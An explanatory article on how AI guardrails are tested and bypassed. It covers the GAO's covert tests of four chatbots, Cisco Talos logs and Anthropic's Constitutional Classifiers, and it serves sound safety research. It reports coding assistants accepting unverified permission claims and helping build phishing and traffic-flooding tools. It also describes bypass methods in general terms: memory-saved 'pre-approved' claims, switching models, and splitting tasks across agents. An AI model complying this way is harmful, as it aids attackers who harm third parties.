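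The sample is also too small for a precise ranking. With about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, a rate of 11% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, and probably more because attacks within one conversation affect each other. Eight models scored between 7.9% and 16.2%, and many of them could easily change places if Cisco repeated the test.

These results are better evidence about refusal training than about complete products. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts, content filters and other checks that an app developer might add. Those checks could stop some of the successful attacks.

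### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers define attack success rate in several ways, and the choice can greatly change the result. Bassani and Sanchez placed each of their 100 harmful requests inside 84 published jailbreak templates, for a total of 8,400 attempts. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the attempts, but at least one template worked for every request. The attack success rate is therefore 10% of attempts or 100% of requests.

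Both figures are correct, but the first reflects the risk from someone who tries one template at random, while the second is closer to the risk from people who keep trying and share what works. The second figure does assume that the attacker can find the right template each time. Nine of the 15 models had a 100% rate by the second measure.

Conley and Chang's 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations in which the attacker succeeded. There were about 4.8 attacks per conversation. If each attack had an independent 11% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once in about 43% of conversations. The true share could be much lower, because one conversation may contain several of the successes.

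Studies also define a successful attack differently. Bassani and Sanchez count an attack as successful when the guard model misses it, while in tests of a main model, the attack must produce an answer that serves the attacker's purpose. Even such an answer may be vague, wrong or easy to find elsewhere. Comparing success rates from two studies without checking their definitions is usually a mistake.

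News coverage can make test results harder to interpret. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Its headline also gives success rates of up to 88%. That matches the highest rate in Cisco's May report, which was for attacks on all subjects against Grok with reasoning turned off. The figure therefore doesn't show that 88% of requests about biological weapons succeed against ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

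Judging thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use software to grade them. Its errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the software flags 95% of harmful answers as harmful, but also 5% of harmless ones. If the true success rate of an attack is 60%, the measured rate is 59%. If the true rate is 2%, the measured rate is about 7%, and most of the answers counted as successes are actually harmless. A small difference between two well-defended models may therefore come from grading errors.

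Conley and Chang used existing labels without rechecking them, and they don't say how many came from people and how many from software. They advise against treating their rates as a true measure of harm.

A guard model's output can also be hard to interpret with software. Young used a rule-based program to sort the outputs into verdicts and found that two guard models sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. The team identified these cases automatically by looking for long conversational replies, and checked only a sample by hand.

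Young considers this especially dangerous because the guard model itself produces harmful text. In most products, though, users never see that text. The more practical danger is that the surrounding software receives no verdict and lets the message through. An app developer can prevent this by blocking or rechecking any message that gets no verdict.

A fixed set of prompts can also make a guardrail look worse than it would in ordinary use. Conley and Chang deliberately included difficult prompts that had worked before, so their rates don't estimate how often everyday conversations go wrong. But a fixed set usually overstates protection against determined attackers, because they learn from each refusal while the prompts stay the same. A developer can fix every failure on the list and still be unprepared for the next variation. Keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly would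 reduce the problem, but testers who can change their approach, as OpenAI's human testers could, imitate a real attacker better. The UK AI Security Institute accounts for this adaptation by measuring how many hours an expert needs to defeat a safeguard.

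## What happens to safeguards in products people use?

Laboratory tests usually examine a guard model or a main model on its own, but someone using ChatGPT or Gemini may encounter several guardrails at once. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested four complete products without telling the companies.

### The GAO's covert tests

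Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the GAO how people could use commercial AI tools to cause harm. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about causing mass casualties with an explosive device, and the other two to one about attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. They used the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

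The tests triggered safeguards on all four products, but the investigators got past them every time. They obtained usable information from each product in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO withheld the prompts from its report, released on 18 November, and did not identify which product gave which answers.

To check the answers, the GAO did its own research, visited sites and consulted experts. It judged the resulting plans "largely viable". The GAO's Kevin Walsh said in a video interview that the experts had confirmed the methods would work, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The GAO's formal claim is narrower, because the agency assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror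 Attacks* (2026). The investigators changed some of their checks for safety, and they didn't test every instruction. They also found mistakes in the answers, including inaccurate maps.

One test per product is far too few to estimate how often the safeguards fail. Still, if each product had a 50% chance of resisting, all four would fail only one time in 16. The result suggests that a patient and capable investigator will usually succeed. It is weaker evidence about novices, and the GAO noted that the time needed could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

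### What the companies said in reply

Anthropic objected to any comparison between the products, and the GAO agreed that its tests didn't support one. It tested each product with only one of the two scenarios, so nobody can tell whether safeguards that were bypassed quickly were weaker or were tested with an easier scenario. The GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results described the products at one point in time.

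Anthropic's more important objection was that the GAO hadn't measured "uplift", or how much more someone can do with a chatbot than without one. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. Yet in its report, quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), the GAO claimed that the products completed in hours what could have taken weeks or months. It also conceded that the details were not novel and that many are on the internet. Without a comparison group, the claim about weeks or months is only an estimate. A proper test would give similar people the same planning task, let half use a chatbot and the other half only a search engine, and have experts grade the results without knowing who had used which.

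The missing comparison matters a great deal for judging how much danger chatbots add to the world, but less for judging whether the guardrails worked. Google's policy, for example, prohibits outputs that enable dangerous real-world activities, whether or not the same information is available elsewhere. OpenAI said three of ChatGPT's responses fell short of its policies.

OpenAI also complained that the GAO hadn't consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere. The complaint is reasonable, since MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the products' answers, outside sources and their own experience. An experienced investigator can fill a gap or discard a bad suggestion where a novice would be stuck, so the quality of the plans partly reflects the investigators' skill. In reply, the GAO pointed to further detail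 in its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had in the end provided information that someone could use in an attack.

Walsh said that representatives of one of the companies, which he didn't name, had gone through more than 300 of the GAO's prompts. They reported that about a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and in another third the model had steered towards something less harmful. These rough figures leave little room for failures, but the investigators needed only a few. Walsh thought this was almost "showing off their safeguards", because the investigators had got what they wanted anyway.

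OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses. If the three it found fault with were among them, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's policies less than 1% of the time. Even a guardrail that handles 99% of messages correctly can fail against someone willing to send a few hundred.

OpenAI then sent the same requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The company said that Astra refused the prompts behind the three bad responses and generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. The GAO's report includes no independent verification of this. The replay also kept the investigators' messages fixed, whereas in a live test they would probably have tried something else if Astra had refused an early request. The replay is good evidence that the old conversations no longer work, but only a new covert test could show how long Astra would keep refusing.

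All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). The companies may well be right, and the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two systems released six months apart shows that safeguards can improve quickly. But the GAO's audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, and any audit that takes this long will describe outdated models by the time it appears. Companies can always give the same reply unless someone repeats the tests regularly.

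SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said instead that it varies its moderation by account, and that the paid American accounts the GAO used pose less risk than free or foreign ones. The GAO may therefore have faced lighter checks than some other users would. This is a weak defence because an attacker can also pay for a subscription.

In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. The GAO had good reason to keep its methods from the public, but a company will struggle to fix a weakness it can't reproduce. Giving each company the details in confidence would help it fix the weakness without making the methods public.

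### Evidence from attackers' own computers

Unlike the GAO, whose investigators posed as criminals, Cisco's threat-intelligence team, Talos, studied prompts from people with apparently criminal aims. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, which can write and run programs for a user, leave logs of prompts on the computer where they run, and Talos collected a large number of these files. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which Talos published in August 2026, concludes that guardrails gave little protection. Most of the time, a user claimed to own the equipment or to have permission to test it, and the model went ahead. The team found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

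IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* compares this to the difficulty of training employees to resist social engineering, in which a fraudster talks someone into breaking the rules. An unsure employee can phone the client or ask a manager, whereas a coding assistant may have only the conversation and the files available to it.

In one set of logs, an operator was building a system to send emails that looked like account updates to very large lists of people. The model at first correctly distinguished between a company emailing its own customers and one emailing people who had never signed up, and it called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the people on the lists were former users of his own service. The model immediately accepted this and treated the ethical problem as resolved, although some of the lists carried the names of other companies.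 It even suggested that those names were just internal labels, an explanation the operator hadn't offered.

Unlike a classifier that fails to recognise harmful content, the model had recognised the problem and described it accurately, but it then gave a single unverified sentence more weight than the evidence in the operator's own files. More examples of harmful emails in the training data would probably not have helped, because the model needed to learn how little such a claim proves.

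Users can also carry a false claim from one session to the next by saving it in the assistant's memory. One operator saved a statement that all his targets were "pre-approved", so he didn't have to make the argument again. A provider could reduce this weakness by trusting anything a user has stored no more than a new message from the same user.

Some claims of permission were true, as far as Talos could tell. One apparently legitimate researcher gave an assistant the written rules of a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its software. The rules listed which systems the researcher could and could not test, and the assistant helped document more than 40 findings. If it had refused, the company would have learned about those flaws later or not at all.

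Models sometimes required evidence of permission. In logs from an apparent novice, the model repeatedly refused to test a company's systems without a link to a bug bounty's rules or a written agreement. It also declined to change or delete anything on a live service. But in some cases, the user only had to repeat that the work was for a bug bounty for the model to continue. Even with the logs, Talos found it difficult to determine whether some operators had a client or had invented one to persuade the model. Better interpretation of the conversation alone therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

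Even a firm refusal may only delay an attack, because the attacker can switch to another model. One Spanish-speaking operator wanted to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, but the first model refused to help. The operator spent a lot of time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the operation went on to copy an app's database with records of more than 1,300 users.

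Another group avoided refusals with a toolkit called Hephaestus, which split each campaign among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow role and without the full objective. Talos, which found little to no evidence of model refusals, says the group broke into several systems, mainly in Southeast Asia. Glukhov and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a filter could correctly judge each part of a task and still miss that the whole was harmful. These break-ins suggest that attackers can now also automate combining the parts.

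Talos' evidence has gaps. The logs come from people who used AI for long enough to leave a record and were careless enough to leave it where someone could find it. People who gave up after a refusal are less likely to appear, so the logs can't establish what share of malicious requests succeed. A log on the user's computer also may not show whether the provider noticed the activity and later closed the account. Cisco has the same commercial interest here as in its laboratory tests. But the logs record real misuse, and in many cases ordinary lies were enough to get past the safeguards.

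### What providers report about their own users

Providers can follow an account over months and compare it with others, which Talos couldn't do from files on a single machine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on the misuse they find.

Much of the misuse looks like office work. *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals* (Lyngaas and Sciutto, 2025) describes two cases from an October 2025 OpenAI report. One user, who OpenAI thought was probably connected to a Chinese government entity, wanted help with a proposal for a tool that would analyse the movements and police records of Uyghurs and other people labelled "high-risk". Another wanted promotional material for a tool that supposedly scans social media for political and religious content. OpenAI banned both users. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the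 findings as "groundless attacks and slanders".

A proposal and a brochure are ordinary documents, and the harm would come from what the tools do and who uses them. OpenAI's conclusion about the first user depended on a judgment about who that person was, which outsiders can't easily check.

The same report described Russian, North Korean and Chinese hackers who used ChatGPT to refine their code or make fraudulent links more convincing. OpenAI's Michael Flossman told reporters at the time that adversaries were improving existing methods rather than inventing new kinds of cyberattack. Within a year, Google's threat-intelligence group reported a more serious case, the first time it had identified a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop (Larsen, 2026, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*). A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that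 the maker has not yet had time to fix.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for patterns across a year of Anthropic's investigations by matching them to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques. They say the results challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or number of techniques is a good guide to how dangerous they are.

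Talos, by contrast, found that an attacker's own skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Both findings could be right. A model can give a novice techniques that used to indicate expertise, while an expert still gets much more out of the same model. If so, a provider that concentrates on accounts whose code looks sophisticated will spend some of its time on novices instead of experts.

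These reports leave out whatever a company failed to notice, so the number of bans is a poor measure of how well it detects misuse. Suppose two providers each ban 100 accounts for fraud. One had 125 fraudsters among its users and caught 80% of them, and the other had 2,000 and caught 5%. Their reports could look the same. A rise in bans from one year to the next could likewise mean better detection or more fraud.

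Outside evidence could help estimate how much misuse providers miss. If Talos gave a provider 50 accounts from its logs and the provider had already banned 20 of them, that would suggest it detects about 40% of such users. The rate for careful criminals would probably be lower, since the people in Talos' logs were careless.

The GAO's tests come close to such a check on a tiny scale, because the agency knew exactly what its investigators had done. One of the four companies suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. The others may have flagged the conversations internally without doing anything the investigators could notice. Even so, 12 hours of attempts to plan an attack on a crowd or an electrical grid should be easier to detect than a polite request for a brochure.

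### Warnings that come too late

Two other companies in the GAO's tests removed parts of the investigators' chat histories. IBTimes UK reports that the auditors couldn't tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors. The investigators had already read the text, so if the removals were deliberate, the companies' systems recognised the harmful content but acted too late to keep it from them.

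Talos describes a similar delay in one series of conversations. A user with little understanding of programming said he wanted to test the defences of his home network, and the model built him a tool that can overload a server with traffic. Later messages made his real purpose clearer, and he seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then objected repeatedly, but by that time he had a basic working version. The late refusals still had some value, because he depended on the model for every repair and had to argue with it each time, but they would have been much more useful before the tool existed.

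A classifier's recall doesn't measure what happens after it flags a conversation. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 dangerous conversations in a month and a classifier flags 90 of them. Staff review 60 of those before the user gets what they want, and intervene effectively in 45. Recall is 90%, but the product stopped fewer than half of the dangerous conversations. A better classifier could raise that final figure only slightly. Adding reviewers, or automatically pausing flagged conversations until someone has reviewed them, would probably help more.

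Delayed and weak responses matter especially when the user's own life is at risk. *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Keesing and Sunderland, 2025) mentions the lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who allegedly obtained detailed instructions from ChatGPT before a fatal suicide attempt.

Harm of this kind can have two different causes. If a classifier gives a suicidal person's messages low scores, its developers need better training examples. If it gives them high scores but the conversation carries on unchanged, the company has to change what a high score triggers instead. A count of flagged messages can show that the company's software had detected a danger, but not which response would have been adequate.

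The usual responses to misuse also suit this situation badly. Closing a fraudster's account protects other people, but doing the same to a suicidal teenager may take away something he relies on and leaves him no safer. A single message may justify only a helpline number, while weeks of messages about the same plan call for a person to step in. Providers therefore need to review accounts for signs of growing distress as well as for violations, and the staff who do this need different training from those who look for hackers.

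Sometimes no warning appears because the company's own rules allow the behaviour. Keesing and Sunderland, of the advocacy group Issue One, cite Wall Street Journal reporting that Meta's assistant and many user-made chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conversations with minors. They add that internal Meta documents had allowed bots to describe children in affectionate or eroticised terms, within certain limits. A classifier that enforced those rules perfectly would have let such descriptions through.

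### Bans and reports to the police

A banned user can switch to a different model, as the Telegram operator did after meeting refusals, and the provider can then no longer see what they are planning. This hardly matters with a spammer, because the provider mainly wants to stop the spam. But if a user has described an attack on a particular place, a ban alone may leave the danger unchanged and remove one of the few chances to notice it growing.

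Hassan has called for AI companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. This is difficult because attackers are extremely rare among a chatbot's users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a service has 100 million users and 10 of them are planning an attack. A system flags 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the others. That system would be far more accurate than any guard model in the published tests. It would still flag about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts would belong to an attacker.

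The innocent people would include novelists, worried relatives and those who study terrorism, and could also include government auditors. If a company had reported the GAO's investigators to the police in spring 2026, it would have been wrong about their intentions, but its decision would have been reasonable given the evidence it had.

Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but they will also make mistakes. If they dismiss 95% of the innocent accounts and three of the nine real attackers, the police receive 56 reports, six of which are about real attackers. A stricter standard for reporting would mean fewer false reports but more missed attackers. If one of the three dismissed users later carried out an attack, the company's records would show that its software had flagged the account and that an employee had decided not to report it.

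## What makes a guardrail resilient?

Guardrails need to be rated by how long they withstand skilled testers. Such testers keep finding ways past them, so whether a guardrail can be bypassed doesn't distinguish good ones from bad ones. Safes are rated in a similar way, by how many minutes they withstand an expert with good tools, since anyone with enough time can open one.

A guardrail is resilient if it takes a lot of work to defeat and if attackers gain little before the provider repairs it. Five quantities measure this resilience.

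| Quantity | A possible measure |
|---|---|
| Effort to defeat | Hours an expert needs to find a working jailbreak |
| Breadth | Share of forbidden requests that the same jailbreak unlocks |
| Quality of the answers | Their detail and accuracy, compared with an unguarded model |
| Time to detect | Days until the provider learns of the jailbreak |
| Time to repair | Days from then until the jailbreak stops working |

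A guardrail can be hard to bypass but slow to be repaired. Suppose attackers find a new way past provider A's guardrail every 100 days, and A takes 50 days to notice and fix each one. They find a new way past provider B's guardrail every 20 days, but B takes only two days to notice and fix it. Attackers then have a working method against A 50% of the time and against B only 10% of the time, even though B's guardrail fails five times as often.

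Disguising a request or an answer to get past a guardrail can also confuse the main model, making its answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It got 74.2% right normally, but only 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model lost most of its expertise under the second disguise. The large difference between the two disguises is worrying because attackers can look for ones that reduce accuracy less.

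*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry group MLCommons, proposes a single figure called the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety in normal use and under jailbreak attempts. A model that responds safely to 98% of plain harmful requests and 78% of disguised ones has a gap of 20 points. A model that scores 60% and 50% has a gap of only 10 points, although it is less safe in both situations. The gap is useful only alongside the two figures it comes from, and it does not measure how quickly a provider notices and fixes a failure.

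### What expert attackers found

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) work with AI companies to test safeguards by posing as attackers. By December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The effort needed to bypass a guardrail varied enormously. When AISI compared two systems' biology safeguards, one held for 10 minutes and the other for more than seven hours. The 10-minute bypass was quick partly because the expert used a publicly known weakness. If someone published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next person might need only minutes, at least until the provider repaired the weakness.

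AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop such a jailbreak. A novice might also be unable to use the result. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that AISI tested whether a model complied, but not whether the information was accurate or accessible to a novice.

Protection also varies between types of harm and between models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Companies often build extra monitoring for one category of harm, which doesn't protect against the others. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to defend, because a strict filter inconveniences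 fewer people. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, even within a defended category.

This explains why the public gets contradictory impressions of the same model. A company can truthfully report that experts spent hours on its biology safeguards, and on the same day a user can post something offensive that the model wrote.

AISI found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. The trend was slightly positive but far too weak to rely on, as differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability, and the competition covered AI agents in particular, so the exact figure matters less than how small it is.

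AISI attributes the big improvements to deliberate investment in safeguards. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its guard model does not improve too.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are mainly designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their "constitution" is a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

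Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company turned this list into classifiers. Claude wrote many requests and answers for every category on the list. Software then translated these into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, and added harmless requests from a contractor to the training data to reduce false alarms. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples, which should be much faster than collecting them from real traffic.

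Anthropic tested a prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 to make it answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power, so the result was weak evidence of what a practical product could achieve.

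The company then built a more practical version and tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on it. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time when the classifiers were added. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

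With a failure rate of 4.4%, about 440 of the 10,000 prompts still worked. The test could not show whether a determined person could turn such successes into a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. After five days nobody had got answers to all eight, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

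By then 339 people who had passed at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. In some ways their task was easier than a real attacker's. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and trained the classifiers on new attacks.

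### Judging the whole exchange at a lower cost

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to write an answer that looked innocent when read without the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the answer in that context as the model writes it.

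The new classifier needed about 50% more compute because a larger model now had to read the answers. The researchers reduced this with a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one for a decision. The small classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm only leads to a second check.

The saving is easy to calculate. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the smaller one costs about one-third of a unit. The smaller one reads everything and passes on about 10%, so the average cost per exchange is:

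1/3 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43

The cascade uses 43% as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. A newer, more efficient second-stage model saved even more compute than the cascade did.

A cascade saves money but can lower recall, because the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. If the first catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests.

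Since the first stage was now the main expense, they looked for something cheaper and chose an activation probe. Their linear probe multiplies each number in the main model's hidden states by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × number₁) + (weight₂ × number₂) + … + constant

The probe reuses numbers the main model has already computed, so it needs very little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

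Training the probe was difficult because it had to score every token, while the labels applied to whole exchanges. If two exchanges began with the same harmless paragraph and only one later became harmful, ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other. The probe would then learn to score the paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting high-scoring tokens much more heavily in training. A token with a score of 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can then give the shared paragraph a low score in both exchanges with almost no penalty, as long as its score rises once the harmful part begins. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily, which is appropriate because a single alarm can stop the whole answer. The researchers also averaged scores over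 16 tokens so that one odd token would not trigger an alarm.

In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of their scores, 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

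The same post reports a "refusal rate" of 0.05% on harmless queries. In the paper, however, 0.05% is the flag rate from a month of shadow deployment, in which a safeguard evaluates real traffic without affecting what users receive. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, and the paper doesn't report how many, so the figure is best read as the share of all queries the system would have blocked, about one in 2,000.

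### Thirteen failures against one

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four versions of its safeguards, with eight target questions for each version. Cunningham and colleagues counted it as a serious failure when a single jailbreak got adequate answers to at least six of the eight. An answer was adequate if it met at least half as many checklist points as an unguarded model's answer.

| Safeguard | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
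|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 |
| Probe and larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The final system's failure rate is just over a quarter of the first one's, but a single failure is very little evidence for a rate. If each attempt has the same small chance of causing a failure, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval for the true rate is then about 10 to 32 per million for the first system (13 failures in 695,000 attempts) and about 0.1 to 28 per million for the final one (one failure in 198,000).

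These ranges overlap a great deal. If the two systems were equally easy to defeat, a result at least this favourable to the final system would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The final system may well be several times more robust, but these counts are not enough to establish that.

The three newer versions all judge the request and the answer together. Combined, they had eight serious failures in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a result this favourable to them less than 5% of the time. The evidence that judging the whole exchange helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the final version improves on the two before it. The saving in computing power is much more certain than either improvement.

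The real uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest. Testers learn from each attempt, so attempts are not independent. Before testers attacked the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with their checklists. Some of these changes probably made the newer systems easier to attack, so the table probably understates the improvement.

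A bounty also measures only what its participants can do. None of them found a jailbreak that got past the two-stage cascade on all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for it. In a post about the final version, Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

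### When do more layers help?

Providers usually reply to such failures that no single safeguard has to be perfect, because there are several. The arithmetic can look very reassuring. Suppose the shop that sells cleaning products has an input check, a main model with refusal training and an output check, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

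0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of harmful requests use technical language that none of the three layers detects. If each layer still misses 10% of harmful requests overall, it misses all of this group and about 5.3% of the rest. The three together now miss slightly more than 5%, about 50 times as many as before. Almost everything that gets through belongs to this group, so a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help.

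Layers therefore work best when they fail for different reasons. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people attempting jailbreaks. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier matched less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

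Anthropic also says that probes are harder to fool, because attackers can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal states. This is plausible, but the recorded attacks cannot be used to test it, because the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe. Participants in the bounty on the final system did have that chance, and they found only one serious failure.

Layers can also fail together because of ordinary bugs in the surrounding software, which Cunningham and colleagues found could be as effective as a jailbreak. For example, if one program passes text to both the input and output checks and cuts off long messages, both checks will miss whatever comes after the cut. Providers need to test the complete system as users receive it, as well as each classifier.

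Even truly independent layers have trouble with persistence. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is:

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> = 63%

An automated attacker can make 1,000 tries quickly, so limiting attempts matters as much as blocking them. If the provider suspends an account after 20 suspicious requests, the chance of success from that account falls to about 2%. The attacker would need 50 accounts to make all 1,000 tries, and opening them takes time and creates another pattern that the provider might notice.

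The 63% figure holds only if attempts are independent, and real attempts rarely are. An attacker who sends the same request 1,000 times may fail every time, but one who changes the request after each refusal can have a much higher chance of success than 63%, particularly after finding a subject or style that all the layers handle badly.

### Bounties and disclosure

A provider can only repair a weakness it knows about, which it may notice in its own traffic or learn of from a report. Bounties encourage reports by paying for them, and the payment rules influence what people look for. Anthropic raised its rewards for jailbreaks that work on many questions and cut them for narrower ones. It also added a bonus for jailbreaks that drew out more detailed answers, which gave testers a reason to look for failures that were both broad and useful to an attacker.

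Many people who find a jailbreak have nowhere suitable to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Researchers can join either company's weapons-related bounties only if the company accepts them and they sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

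Secrecy is useful because criminals can immediately use a published jailbreak. But Anthropic's agreement bars participants from discussing even a resolved jailbreak without permission. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the prompts and harmful answers secret but letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period. They would also let researchers report to governments and other affected companies.

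Google argues that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both could be right, since blocking a known class is easier than removing the weakness behind it. If repairs take a long time, developers also have more reason to learn about problems early.

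Gleave and Barton-Cooper's main proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, judge their severity and notify every affected company. It would also publish how long each company took to repair its models. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988, and AISI has looked at adapting such practices with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Both men have a stake in the subject, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks himself. Still, published repair times would fill a gap, because outsiders can measure how long a guardrail takes to defeat but usually can't find out how long a provider took to notice and repair a failure.

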